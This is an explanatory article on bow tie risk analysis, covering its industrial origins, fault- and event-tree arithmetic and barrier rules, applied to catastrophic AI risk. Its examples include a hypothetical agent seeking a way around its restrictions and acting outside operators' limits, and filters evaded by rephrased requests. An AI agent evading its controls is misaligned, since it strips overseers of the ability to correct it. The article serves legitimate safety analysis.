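# Bow tie analysis of catastrophic AI risk

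## What a bow tie diagram shows and where it came from

Bow tie analysis is a risk assessment method that developed in the chemical and oil industries. An analyst draws one unwanted event in the middle of a page, with lines connecting it to possible causes on the left and possible harms on the right, and then marks on each line the measures meant to stop the sequence at that point. The lines meet in the middle and fan out on both sides, so the diagram looks like a bow tie. Companies in oil and gas, mining, shipping, aviation and healthcare use the method. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also proposed it for catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a severe breakdown of political and social order. Some researchers want to use it to map the controls that an AI company has in place, and others want to use it to calculate how likely a catastrophe is.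 A third group thinks that a chain of events is the wrong model of how AI systems cause harm.

### The parts of the diagram

A plant may need to keep gas under pressure in a steel vessel, even though the pressure could kill somebody. The pressurised gas is the *hazard*, a source of possible harm that people keep because it is useful. A hazard is present even when nothing is wrong. *Challenges in Constructing Bow Tie Diagrams*, by the process safety consultancy Primatech, classifies flammability as a hazard but not fire.

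The *top event*, at the centre of the diagram, is the moment when the operators have lost control over the hazard but the final harm has not yet happened. For the vessel, this is the loss of containment, when the wall or a fitting gives way and gas starts to escape.

The *threats* on the left are the causes that could bring this about if nothing stopped them. For the vessel, an archived 2023 version of Wikipedia's *Bow-tie diagram* lists corrosion, abrasion, fatigue or an outside blow that weakens the wall, pressure that rises beyond what a sound vessel can bear, and somebody opening a valve by mistake. The UK Civil Aviation Authority says each threat should be able to cause the top event independently of the others, and warns against the very common mistake of listing a failed control as a threat. For example, the threat to the vessel is rising pressure rather than a stuck relief valve,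 which has no effect until the pressure rises.

The *consequences* are on the right. Escaping gas can produce a pressure wave and flying debris, which can injure people and wreck nearby buildings. The plant can also lose its product.

*Barriers* sit on the lines. A relief valve that vents the gas before the vessel bursts is a *preventive barrier*, because it keeps a threat from causing the top event. A control room built to withstand the pressure wave is a *mitigative barrier*, because it limits the harm after the vessel has burst. The diagram also shows how barriers can decay. If deposits can clog the relief valve, the clogging is a *degradation factor*, which the analyst attaches to the valve and not to the main line. Some useful safety measures do not pass the tests for a barrier. Inspecting the vessel's wall, for example, stops nothing unless somebody acts on the result.

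### Drawing one

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes technical standards, describes the procedure in IEC 31010, its 2019 catalogue of risk assessment techniques. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces that standard unchanged. A team, usually in a workshop, works in this order:

1. Put the event of interest in the central knot.
2. List the sources of risk on the left, and join each to the knot with a line that stands for the mechanism by which it could lead to the event.
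3. Draw the barriers for each mechanism as vertical bars across its line.
4. On the right, draw lines radiating from the knot to each potential consequence.
5. Add vertical bars on these lines for the controls that act after the event.
6. Add the factors that might cause the controls to fail (the standard uses the older name, escalation factors), together with the controls against those factors.
7. If useful, show the management functions that support the controls, such as training and inspection, underneath, and link each to the control it supports.

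The standard allows both hazards and threats on the left-hand side. The fullest guide to the method, CCPS and Energy Institute's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), separates them. It starts with the hazard and the top event together, covers the consequences before the threats, and ends with a review of the finished diagram. Defining the hazard first helps because the hazard sets the scope of everything else, so a generic hazard leads to a generic diagram. Primatech gives "flammable material" as an example of a hazard too vague to be useful. "Flammable hexane stored in tank TK-1" is better, and the location, quantity and storage conditions may also matter.

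According to Standards Malaysia, a bow tie is a simplified version of two more formal diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree. It suits situations that are too complex for a single line from cause to consequence but do not need both full diagrams. A team can use it to analyze a possible accident or to reconstruct one that has happened. When the consequence of one event is the cause of another, the team can link several bow ties in a cascade.

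### Why the centre is the moment of losing control

The position of the top event determines what the rest of the diagram can contain. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top event* describes it as an unsafe state that is not yet an accident. For a car on a busy motorway, the top event is the driver losing control, not the crash. Many causes can lead to that point, many outcomes are still possible, and somebody may still be able to do something about them. A 2022 article by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells bow tie software, likewise describes the top event as a change in the state of the hazard from which recovery is still possible.

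Primatech illustrates the choice of top event with a chemical reactor whose contents can react out of control. It considers loss of temperature control too early and the blast wave from an explosion too late. It calls the bursting of the reactor from excess pressure arguably the best choice.

Suppose the team chooses the loss of temperature control as the top event. The relief valve and the emergency cooling then fall on the right, among the measures for limiting an accident, although nothing has left the reactor. The diagram also leaves out corrosion, which can burst a reactor at its normal temperature. If the team instead chooses the blast wave, and the escaping gas is flammable, gas detectors and the removal of ignition sources end up on the left with the measures that keep the reactor whole, and little remains on the right except shelter and medical care. In the extreme case, the team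 chooses a consequence as the top event and the diagram has no right side. Nothing in it then prompts the team to ask what it would do once prevention had failed.

A top event can also be defined too narrowly or too broadly. "Tank overflow" leaves out every other way a tank can lose its contents, while "loss of process fluid" combines liquid and vapour, which may need different barriers. Primatech prefers "loss of hydrocarbon from tank". A single hazard can have several top events, each of which needs its own diagram. For example, an operator loading catalyst into a reactor from a platform could be exposed to the catalyst or fall off the platform.

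Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method* describes choosing the exact moment of the top event as largely subjective and pragmatic. It advises teams to start with a plain "loss of control" and revisit the wording once they have drawn the rest of the diagram.

### A disputed origin

Most histories of the bow tie begin in 1979 with Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company. CCPS and Energy Institute give the usual account, that the earliest mention appears in ICI's notes for a lecture on hazard analysis at the University of Queensland in Australia. They add that the exact origin is not completely clear, and Risktec (2018), a paper by a risk consultancy, calls the origins "a little hazy".

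The Queensland lecture may never have taken place. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a 2017 history by a former ICI engineer, traces the notes to a two-week course that ICI's Mond Division ran for its own staff. Staff at the University of Queensland received the 1979 edition only in 2007. The notes contained an internal paper on the bow tie by David Gill of the Mond Division, and one former colleague remembers him presenting the technique as early as 1975. Gill probably built on earlier work. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* reports a belief that the drawings evolved from the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and were first called "butterfly diagrams".

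A rival claim places the diagram's origin in Ballarat, Victoria, Australia. The archived Wikipedia article contains a first-person account by the diagram's self-described originator, evidently Derek Viner, who taught occupational safety at the Ballarat College of Advanced Education. Histories that credit Viner date his lecture to 1979, but his account gives the year as either 1979 or 1980. He was explaining a general model of how damage comes about, and his students stared at him blankly. So he drew a small circle for the start of a fall, added slips, trips and knocks on the left, and put the possible outcomes on the right, from regained balance to a fall to another level. Someone in the room said it looked like a bow tie. Students from ICI's Melbourne office were in the class, and he presumes they took the drawing back to the company without crediting him.

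Both stories come from interested parties who were writing decades later, but the dates favour ICI. Viner's drawing could be the source only if a British training course had picked it up from a classroom in Victoria within the same year, and even that is impossible if the memory of 1975 is right. Viner's account could still be true, since two teachers could easily have arrived at so simple a picture separately. His version also matters for later uses because he defined the central event precisely, as the moment when control is lost over the damaging properties of a source of energy, and extended the definition to sources of loss that involve no energy.

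The method spread after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that operators understood far too little about their hazards, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The historie of bowtie*, and Shell adopted the bow tie in the early 1990s. Shell may have learned of the diagram from ICI. In the IChemE history, an ICI engineer recalls teaching the hazard analysis course with Gill in the Netherlands in 1991 to Shell staff who had not seen the diagram before. Shell also funded safety research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, which, according to Pilkington, developed the bow tie further. Other large companies had adopted it by the end of the 1990s.

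For years each company drew the diagrams in its own way. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute, a professional body in London, tried to standardize the terms and rules in their 2018 guide. Although the bow tie had been in use for about forty years, they issued the guide as a "concept book", the form CCPS uses for techniques that are not yet accepted standard practice or on which the industry has not reached consensus.

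### From pressure vessels to AI

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) examined ten risk assessment techniques from other industries that could be used by companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They recommended bow tie analysis because it is simple and focuses on controls, but cautioned that none of the ten would be sufficient to assess catastrophic risk.

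To draw such a diagram for AI, a team must first choose the hazard, the equivalent of the gas in the vessel. "Advanced AI" is as vague as "flammable material". One candidate is a capability, such as a model's ability to give expert help with modifying viruses, which is valuable in a vaccine laboratory but dangerous elsewhere. Another is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A third is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, with access to tools such as a code terminal, a payment account or a company's internal network. The developer keeps each of these hazards on purpose. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction as process engineers, arguing that capabilities are sources of risk and not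 risks themselves. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities therefore describes the hazard and not a top event, because nobody has yet lost control of anything.

For misuse, a reasonable top event is *someone who intends mass harm obtaining usable help from the model*. The developer has then lost control over who benefits from the capability, but the person must still acquire materials, then build and release a weapon. "A hostile user opens an account" would be too early, since the model may refuse every request, and "an engineered virus is spreading" would be too late.

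For loss of control, where the system itself acts against its operators' wishes, the top event could be that *an agent acts outside the limits its operators have set*. Writers on AI risk often use "loss of control" for the final catastrophe, in which people can no longer correct or shut down a powerful system, but in a bow tie that is a consequence. If it were the top event, the right side of the diagram would be almost empty, because recovery would already be out of reach. A team could also set the top event too early, at the moment when training gives a model a goal that its developers did not intend. That would put every restriction on what the agent can do on the right side, even though the agent had not yet done anything, and it would leave out agents that exceed their limits through simple error.

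The table gives one illustration of each part.

| Part | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A public model that can give expert help with modifying viruses | An agent with access to a company's internal network |
| Threat | A hostile user presents a weapons question as vaccine research | The agent meets an obstacle and looks for a way around its restrictions |
| Preventive barrier | A filter that blocks the answer | A permission system that refuses the action |
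| Top event | Someone who intends mass harm obtains usable help | The agent acts outside the limits its operators have set |
| Mitigative barrier | A DNA supplier screens the order and refuses it | Operators revoke the agent's access |
| Consequence | An epidemic | A powerful system that people can no longer shut down |
| Degradation factor | New phrasings that the filter does not recognise | Software updates that leave gaps in the permissions |

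Theft of the weights can be another threat in the misuse diagram, or it can have its own diagram whose consequence feeds into the misuse diagram, in the kind of cascade that IEC 31010 allows. Structural risks are harder to place. Koessler and Schuett use the term for dangers that arise from the interplay of economic, political and social forces, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Competition has no moment at which somebody loses control, so it can appear in a bow tie only as a degradation factor. The same commercial pressure could weaken every barrier in the table at once.

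## How the fault tree and the event tree join at the top event

A bow tie simplifies and joins two diagrams that engineers use to calculate risk. Its left half comes from the *fault tree*, which traces an event back to the combinations of failures that cause it. Its right half comes from the *event tree*, which follows an event forward through the success or failure of each later safeguard. An analyst who keeps both trees in full can calculate how often to expect each consequence. The trees meet at the top event, and the calculation can go wrong there because a bow tie treats every occurrence of that event as the same, whatever caused it.

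### Gates and minimal cut sets

An engineer named Watson at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, as Andrews and Lunt recount in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*. Engineers draw the tree upright, with the event they want to explain at the top. In a bow tie diagram the tree lies on its side, but that event is still called the "top event".

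Below the top event, *gates* show how smaller failures combine. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and that of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In one of Andrews and Lunt's examples, a fire protection system fails to respond if it does not detect the fire or if the water does not come on, so an OR gate joins those two failures. Detection fails only if the smoke detector and the heat detector both miss the fire, so an AND gate joins those. The water stays off if the pump does not start or the nozzles are clogged, so another OR gate joins those.

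A *cut set* is any set of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is a *minimal cut set* if removing any one failure would leave a set that is no longer enough. The fire system has three minimal cut sets: the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two detectors together. The two detectors plus the pump are a cut set but not a minimal one, because the pump alone is enough. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of the method by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the formal definition. Let π(S) = 1 if the failures in a set S cause the top event, and π(S) = 0 if they do not. Then C is a minimal cut set when π(C) = 1 and π(C′) = 0 for every smaller set C′ inside C.

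In a large tree nobody can find the minimal cut sets by eye, so analysts use algebra. Andrews and Lunt take a system with four components, A to D. It fails when B fails, at least one of A, B and C fails, and either D fails or A and C both fail. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, this becomes:

Top event = B · (A + B + C) · (D + A · C)

The failure of B already satisfies the first bracket, so that bracket drops out. Multiplying out the rest gives:

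Top event = B · D + A · B · C

The minimal cut sets are therefore {B, D} and {A, B, C}. Two engineers may draw different trees for this system, but if the logic is the same, they will find the same two sets.

The list of minimal cut sets is useful even without probabilities. Andrews and Lunt also analyze a tank that a pump could overfill, with one level sensor for normal control and another for a safety trip. Eight of the nine minimal cut sets they count are pairs of failures. The ninth is a single failure, in which a relay's contacts stick closed and keep the pump running. The safety trip cannot prevent the overfill in this case because it stops the pump through the same relay.

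Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which routes to AI harm to quantify and guard against first. In one of their examples, the minimal cut sets depend on how the gates are grouped. The top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are that AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI-driven targeting delivers them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify them. By the usual convention, AND binds more tightly than OR, which would make amplification a minimal cut set by itself, even with no fakes to amplify. A more plausible grouping requires the fakes together with any one of the other three. Preventing the fakes would then block all three routes to the top event instead of only one.

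### Putting probabilities on the gates

If the inputs to a gate are independent, two formulas cover most trees:

- **AND gate:** P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- **OR gate:** P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example, three failures with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 enter an AND gate, which gives 0.012. That result and a fourth failure, with a probability of 0.1, enter an OR gate. The top event therefore has a probability of 1 − 0.988 × 0.9, or 0.1108.

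Adding 0.012 and 0.1 would have given 0.112, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which both occur. Engineers often accept this shortcut, the *rare-event approximation*, because removing the double counting can take an enormous number of steps. Andrews and Lunt estimate that a tree with 100,000 minimal cut sets has about five billion pairs to correct for, and far more triples. The approximation becomes inaccurate when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent minimal cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1. These probabilities add up to 1, which would make the top event certain, but its true probability is 0.65.

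The rare-event approximation overestimates risk, which is the safer error, but treating one failure as two independent failures can underestimate it. Suppose both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The output also has a probability of 0.1, but multiplying the input probabilities gives 0.01, which is ten times too low. Multiplying the failure rates of several barriers therefore makes sense only if they fail independently, which is a disputed assumption for AI.

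### How an event tree branches

An event tree starts from one event and splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. In a nuclear plant, each sequence ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Event tree*. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

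The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on everything that has already happened on that path. If the mains power has failed, for example, the analyst uses the probability that an emergency pump fails without mains power rather than its probability of failing on an ordinary day. The probabilities of the two branches at each split add up to one, so the probabilities of all the end points do too, and the analyst can check the arithmetic by adding them up.

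Fault trees can also appear on the right-hand side. Touzet and colleagues say that analysts commonly draw an event tree for what follows an initiating event and use a fault tree to work out how likely each safety system in the event tree is to fail. A bow tie shows each of those systems as a single bar.

### Bow ties with and without numbers

*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) defines a bow tie as two trees linked at their roots by the top event. The paper represents a barrier on the left as an INHIBIT gate, whose output occurs if the threat occurs and the barrier does not stop it. This amounts to an AND gate whose inputs are the threat and the barrier's failure.

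The left side of a plain bow tie is a fault tree with a fixed shape. Each threat can cause the top event independently, so an OR gate joins the threats. A threat causes the top event only if every barrier on its line fails, so an AND gate joins the threat to those failures. Each line is one minimal cut set. This shape cannot represent two threats that cause the top event only when they coincide, an alarm that needs two of its three sensors, or a single fault that disables barriers on several lines. To represent these, an analyst has to draw the gates explicitly.

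De Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016), in *The Bowtie Method: A Review*, found two kinds of bow tie in the literature. Most quantitative bow ties combine a fault tree, an event tree and barriers to calculate risk, while qualitative ones use simpler cause-and-effect scenarios to communicate it. They see a place for both but ask people to state which one they are using. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its bow tie guidance that the diagram does not quantify risk unless the analyst links it to a fault tree or an event tree.

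A line with three barriers can be less safe than a line with two, which a reader may miss if the diagram has no numbers. Three barriers that each fail half the time let through 12.5% of threats, while two that each fail 10% of the time let through only 1%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In the misuse diagram, for example, the top event is that someone who intends mass harm obtains usable weapon instructions from a model. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of real risk.

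One threat is that such a person asks for the instructions through an ordinary account. Suppose there are 50 serious attempts a year, where an attempt means one person's whole campaign, however many prompts it takes. Three barriers could stop each attempt. The model's trained refusals fail in 10% of attempts, a filter on its answers fails in 5%, and an identity check for users of advanced biology features fails in 50%. Each percentage is a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a barrier does not work when it is needed. It has to be measured per campaign because the attempts are counted that way. A filter that misses 5% of individual prompts could miss far more than 5% of campaigns, because a persistent user can keep rephrasing the question.

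The other threat is theft of the model's weights. Suppose there are two attempts a year. Access controls fail to stop 2% of them, and a limit on how much data can leave the servers fails to stop 20%. To keep the example short, assume that any successful thief intends mass harm and can get the model to work.

| Threat (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance that all barriers fail | Top events a year |
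|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through an account | 50 | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| Theft of the weights | 2 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Total | | | 0.133 |

The number of attempts is a frequency, not a probability, so it can be larger than one. Frequencies also simplify the OR gate because expected numbers of events can be added without correction, even if both kinds occur in the same year. The two results add up to 0.133 a year, or one top event every seven and a half years on average. If top events occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.133), or about 12.5%.

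The analyst then moves to the event tree on the right side. *Bow tie* (Iddir, 2015) describes the same order of work, in which the analyst first estimates the frequency of the central event and then assigns failure probabilities to the barriers in the event tree. This example has three barriers. First, the provider monitors conversations to identify the person in time for the police to act, which fails 40% of the time. Second, a DNA supplier screens the person's order so that it can refuse it, which fails 30% of the time. Third, if the person releases a virus, an emergency response tries to contain it, which fails 50% of the time.

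| What happens after the top event (invented figures) | Probability | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring works and the police stop the person | 0.60 | 0.0798 |
| Monitoring fails, but the supplier refuses the order | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | 0.0372 |
| Monitoring and screening fail, but the response contains the outbreak | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06 | 0.0080 |
| All three fail and an epidemic spreads | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.06 | 0.0080 |

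Three barriers with two branches each could produce eight paths. The tree has only four because once one barrier works, the later ones have nothing to stop. The tree also assumes that everyone who gets the instructions tries to use them and has the skill to do so. A fuller tree would have branches for people who give up or make a mistake in the laboratory.

The worst outcome occurs about 0.0080 times a year, or once in 125 years. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Limits to bow-tie quantification* advises treating such results as orders of magnitude, because the inputs are uncertain. An analyst with inputs this rough would report something like "about one in a hundred a year". The extra digits are here only so that readers can follow the calculation.

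### What the top event leaves out

The event tree above applies the same 40% failure rate for monitoring to every top event. But the provider can only monitor conversations on its own servers, so if a thief copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere, monitoring fails 100% of the time.

The two causes therefore need separate calculations:

- **Misuse through an account:** 0.125 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0075 a year
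- **Theft of the weights:** 0.008 × 1.00 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.0012 a year

The worst outcome now occurs about 0.0087 times a year instead of 0.0080, and theft's share of it rises from 6% to 14%. Andrews and Lunt describe a standard measure of this kind, the *Fussell-Vesely importance*, which is the proportion of the total probability that comes from the minimal cut sets containing a given failure. When both causes share the right side of the diagram, the measure cannot reflect any difference in what follows each cause. The diagram multiplies both by the same 0.06, so theft's share of epidemics must equal its share of top events, which is 6%.

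The total changes by only 9%, far less than the uncertainty in any real estimate of this sort. The shared version is more misleading as a guide to where to spend money. Perfect monitoring would leave all of the 0.0012 a year that comes from theft, but in the shared version it reduces the worst outcome to zero. The shared version also makes security for the weights look less valuable than it is. Halving the number of thefts would prevent 0.0006 epidemics a year, but the shared version gives 0.00024.

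A shared event tree can use an average failure rate for monitoring, but the average holds only for the present mix of causes. Weighted by how often each cause occurs, monitoring fails 43.6% of the time, and putting that number into the shared tree gives the correct result of 0.0087. If the company improves its filter so that it fails in 0.5% of attempts instead of 5%, misuse through accounts causes 0.0125 top events a year, while theft still causes 0.008. The shared tree with the old average then puts the worst outcome at 0.0013 a year, but the separate calculations give about 0.0020, of which theft accounts for 62%. The average becomes more misleading as the company gets better at stopping misuse through accounts.

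In *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, a paper on nuclear risk, Kaplan (1982) proposed a way around this by treating an event tree as a matrix of the chances of moving from several *entry states* to several *exit states*. In the misuse example, the entry states are the two ways someone can have obtained the instructions, and each has its own row in the matrix.

| Entry state (invented figures) | Police stop the person | Supplier refuses the order | Response contains the outbreak | Epidemic |
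|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions obtained through an account | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Instructions obtained from stolen weights | 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the first row by 0.125 and the second by 0.008, then adding down each column, gives the frequency of each outcome. For an epidemic, the sum is 0.0075 + 0.0012 = 0.0087, as before. A bow tie with an undivided top event has a matrix with a single row.

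In practice, nuclear analysts keep several rows. They usually sort the accident sequences that damage a reactor core into 20 to 40 groups, using features such as the pressure in the reactor and whether the core melted early or late, and then study what follows for each group. The missing fact can also go into the event tree. In the misuse example, the first branch after the top event would depend on whether the person used the provider's servers, and monitoring would appear only on the side where they did.

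The cause of a top event can affect which response is right, as well as how often a barrier fails. Arnaboldi and Aspinall analyze the outage of October 2021, when Facebook and its other services went offline for about six hours. Their top event is the failure of the company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Either a faulty update or an attack could cause this failure. Engineers should log in remotely to correct a faulty update, but during an attack the company should cut off remote access to keep the intruder out. The cause was a faulty update, but in Arnaboldi and Aspinall's account a security response blocked remote access anyway, and the engineers had to go to the servers in person. A diagram that lists both measures as barriers on its right side would count blocking remote access as protection, even though it prolonged this outage. Arnaboldi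 and Aspinall built their diagram afterwards from accounts by Facebook and the internet company Cloudflare, and borrowed the attack branch from an earlier paper. The diagram is good evidence that such a conflict can occur, but not of how common it is.

The simplest way to repair the misuse diagram is to split it into two, one with instructions obtained through an account as its top event and the other with instructions obtained from stolen weights. Supplier screening and emergency response could appear in both diagrams, but the analyst would have to check whether they fail equally often in each. Someone who can question a stolen model for months, with no safeguards and no risk of losing an account, may prepare more carefully and be harder for a supplier to catch.

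The general rule follows from the arithmetic. If cause *i* produces the top event *fᵢ* times a year, then:

Frequency of a consequence = f₁ × P(consequence | top event, cause 1) + f₂ × P(consequence | top event, cause 2) + …

A single right side replaces all of these conditional probabilities with one. This is valid for every mix of causes only if the probabilities are equal, so causes can share a right side only when what follows the top event does not depend on which of them produced it.

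## What counts as a barrier

The calculations above multiplied the failure rates of all the bars on a line, which is meaningful only if each bar stands for a control that could stop the path by itself. Teams without clear rules draw many bars that could not stop it. Members of the project team behind the 2018 guide by CCPS and the Energy Institute reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram for well control that has 20 preventive and 32 mitigative barriers. They warn that such a long list gives managers and operators a false sense of security by making an accident look impossible. When a team follows the guide's rules, each threat usually has one to five barriers.

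### Effective, independent and auditable

CCPS and the Energy Institute require every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable.

An *effective* preventive barrier can, on its own, completely end the sequence that a threat has started. A mitigative barrier need only reduce the harm. A preventive barrier can sometimes fail and still meet the test, as long as it ends the sequence when it works. A relief valve that sticks once in every hundred demands is still a barrier, because the vessel does not burst when the valve opens. An identity check that turns away half of all hostile users is also a barrier, because it stops the users it turns away. A message reminding users that the provider forbids weapons research is not a barrier, because a determined user can click past it.

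Barriers are *independent* if no significant common mode of failure would degrade two or more of them on the same path at the same time. The word "significant" leaves room for judgement. DNV GL and CGE, the two companies whose staff wrote the guide, omit it from their slides on the method, but few plants could meet that stricter definition literally because most of their equipment shares a power supply or a maintenance crew. The project team adds that a barrier must also be independent of the threat. If the threat is an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, a monitoring system that the same account can switch off is not independent.

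A barrier is *auditable* if somebody can check that it works when needed. For this, the guide recommends a performance standard, a measurable statement of what the barrier must do. The standard can cover functionality, reliability, availability and survivability. For a filter on a model's answers, it might state which kinds of weapons advice the filter must block, how often the filter may miss them, which customers and products it must cover, and how well it must withstand a user trying to break it.

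### Detect, decide, act

Many barriers are *active*, which means they must detect a problem, decide what to do and act to stop it. An emergency shutdown valve is not a barrier by itself, because it needs a pressure sensor to detect the problem and a controller to signal it to close. A *passive* barrier, such as a fire wall, protects people without anyone or anything taking action.

The guide divides barriers into five types. The plant examples in the table come from DNV GL and CGE, and the AI examples are illustrations.

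| Type | How it works | Plant example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive hardware | Is always present and needs no action | A fire wall | A computer with no connection to any outside network |
| Active hardware | Hardware or software detects, decides and acts | An automatic safety system | A filter that blocks an answer automatically |
| Active hardware and human | Equipment and people share the work, with at least one necessary human action | An emergency system that an operator activates | A classifier flags a conversation and a reviewer suspends the account |
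| Active human | People detect, decide and act, with some help from equipment | Someone sees a fire and people evacuate | An engineer notices an agent misbehaving and cuts its access |
| Continuous hardware | Acts all the time | An electric current that protects steel from corrosion | A limiter that slows all data leaving the servers where the weights are stored |

*More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities* explains that a continuous barrier has only the "act" part because its designers did the detecting and deciding in advance. Labelling each barrier's type helps a team notice when a whole line of barriers depends on one type, such as barriers that all need people to react correctly under pressure.

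### Why a classifier, a reviewer and a suspension are one barrier

Suppose that a provider runs a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. A reviewer reads the flagged conversations and decides which users are dangerous, and the provider then suspends their accounts. These steps are the detect, decide and act parts of one barrier, not three separate barriers, because none of them could stop a user alone. A flag has no effect if nobody reads it, the reviewer sees only what the classifier has flagged, and the provider suspends no account until the reviewer decides. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, an American Institute of Chemical Engineers paper, gives a similar example from a chemical plant, where gas detection, the operator's assessment and the emergency shutdown should appear as one barrier.

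Counting the parts of one barrier as separate barriers can make it look much more reliable than it is. As an invented example, suppose a barrier needs three parts to work, and each fails independently 10% of the time. If the parts were separate barriers, a hostile user would get through only when all three failed, or 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Because the barrier needs all three, the user gets through when any one fails, or 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A diagram that shows three barriers therefore understates the failure rate by a factor of 271.

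Even when drawn as a single bar, the suspension may not belong on the left side of the diagram. If the model answers within seconds and the reviewer takes a day, the user already has the instructions by the time the suspension takes effect. The top event has happened, and the suspension can only cut off further help. It becomes a preventive barrier if the provider withholds the suspicious answer until the reviewer has decided.

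The suspension must also stop the person, not only the account. A suspended user may be able to open a new account an hour later, so the suspension does not end the threat unless the provider can recognise people who return.

### Degradation factors and their controls

The analyst draws a degradation factor, such as clogging in a relief valve, on a side branch that leads to the barrier. *Degradation controls*, the measures that keep the factor from weakening the barrier, go on the same branch. They do not have to be effective, independent and auditable, because they protect the barrier rather than block the main path.

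The account suspension could have at least two side branches. One factor is a backlog that leaves reviewers days behind, and a reserve of trained reviewers is a control against it. Another factor is new phrasing that the classifier does not recognise, and the control is a team that searches for such phrasing and engineers who retrain the classifier on what the team finds.

Human error usually belongs on these branches too. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* advises against drawing it as a direct threat. A tired reviewer who clears a dangerous conversation weakens the suspension barrier, but this causes no harm unless the user is hostile.

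The project team illustrates degradation with a tank that could overflow. One of the main barriers is an alarm triggered by a very high liquid level, with an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. This barrier could fail because nobody identified the need for it, because nobody inspects it, or because a technician returned it to service incorrectly after maintenance. The corresponding controls are a hazard identification programme, an inspection plan, and clear procedures for competent staff. These controls all belong to the plant's general management system.

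Degradation controls can also degrade. The guide's *multi-level bow tie* adds branches to show how, such as what would weaken the training of an operator who supports an alarm. These branches soon make the diagram hard to read, and CCPS and the Energy Institute tell teams to use degradation factors and controls sparingly.

Analysts often draw degradation controls on the main path by mistake. According to *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*, which predates the guide, this makes a line look as if it has more barriers than it does. *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* suggests that people make such mistakes partly because they assume bow ties are as easy to draw as they are to read.

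### Training, policies and barriers that appear twice

According to the project team, training, audits, maintenance programmes and contractor management influence many or all of the barriers but are not barriers themselves. Teams tend to want the diagram to include these activities, along with everything else they do for safety. The project team cites a diagram of the Texas City refinery explosion in the style of the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes in them. The diagram shows 17 problems with equipment and management, but they do not represent 17 failed barriers.

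A simple check is whether a proposed barrier would stop the threat if every other barrier on the line were gone. A well-trained operator with instruments and a cooling system can stop a reaction from overheating, but training alone cannot. Training could appear as a degradation control on that operator's barrier, where a mistake would be especially serious, but adding it to every barrier that involves a person would clutter the diagram.

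AI companies have many controls of this kind. A usage policy that forbids weapons research gives the provider grounds to suspend an account, but it does not block a request. A published safety framework may oblige the company to build safeguards that can stop an agent, but the framework does not stop one itself.

Analysts can also count one barrier twice on the same line. Suppose a provider uses the same classifier to check each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. If the classifier goes offline, both checks stop working. The shared relay in the earlier tank example was a similar flaw. The project team counts four barriers on the line in its rising pressure example, but allows a fifth if the alarm and the normal control system have separate instruments.

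The same barrier may appear on several lines, since one filter can block requests from many kinds of user. Six bars on six lines may therefore represent a single piece of software, whose failure would weaken all six lines at once. Commercial pressure can also weaken several barriers at once, even if they share no equipment. How often AI barriers fail together is a separate question, which matters most for calculating risk.

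### Testing the barriers in published AI bow ties

Two surveys of AI risk management contain short example bow ties. In the one by Touzet and colleagues, the top event is that people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The preventive barriers are red teaming, constrained computing resources and interpretability tools. The mitigative barriers are coordinated international shutdown protocols, human-in-the-loop oversight and incident response that operators have planned in advance.

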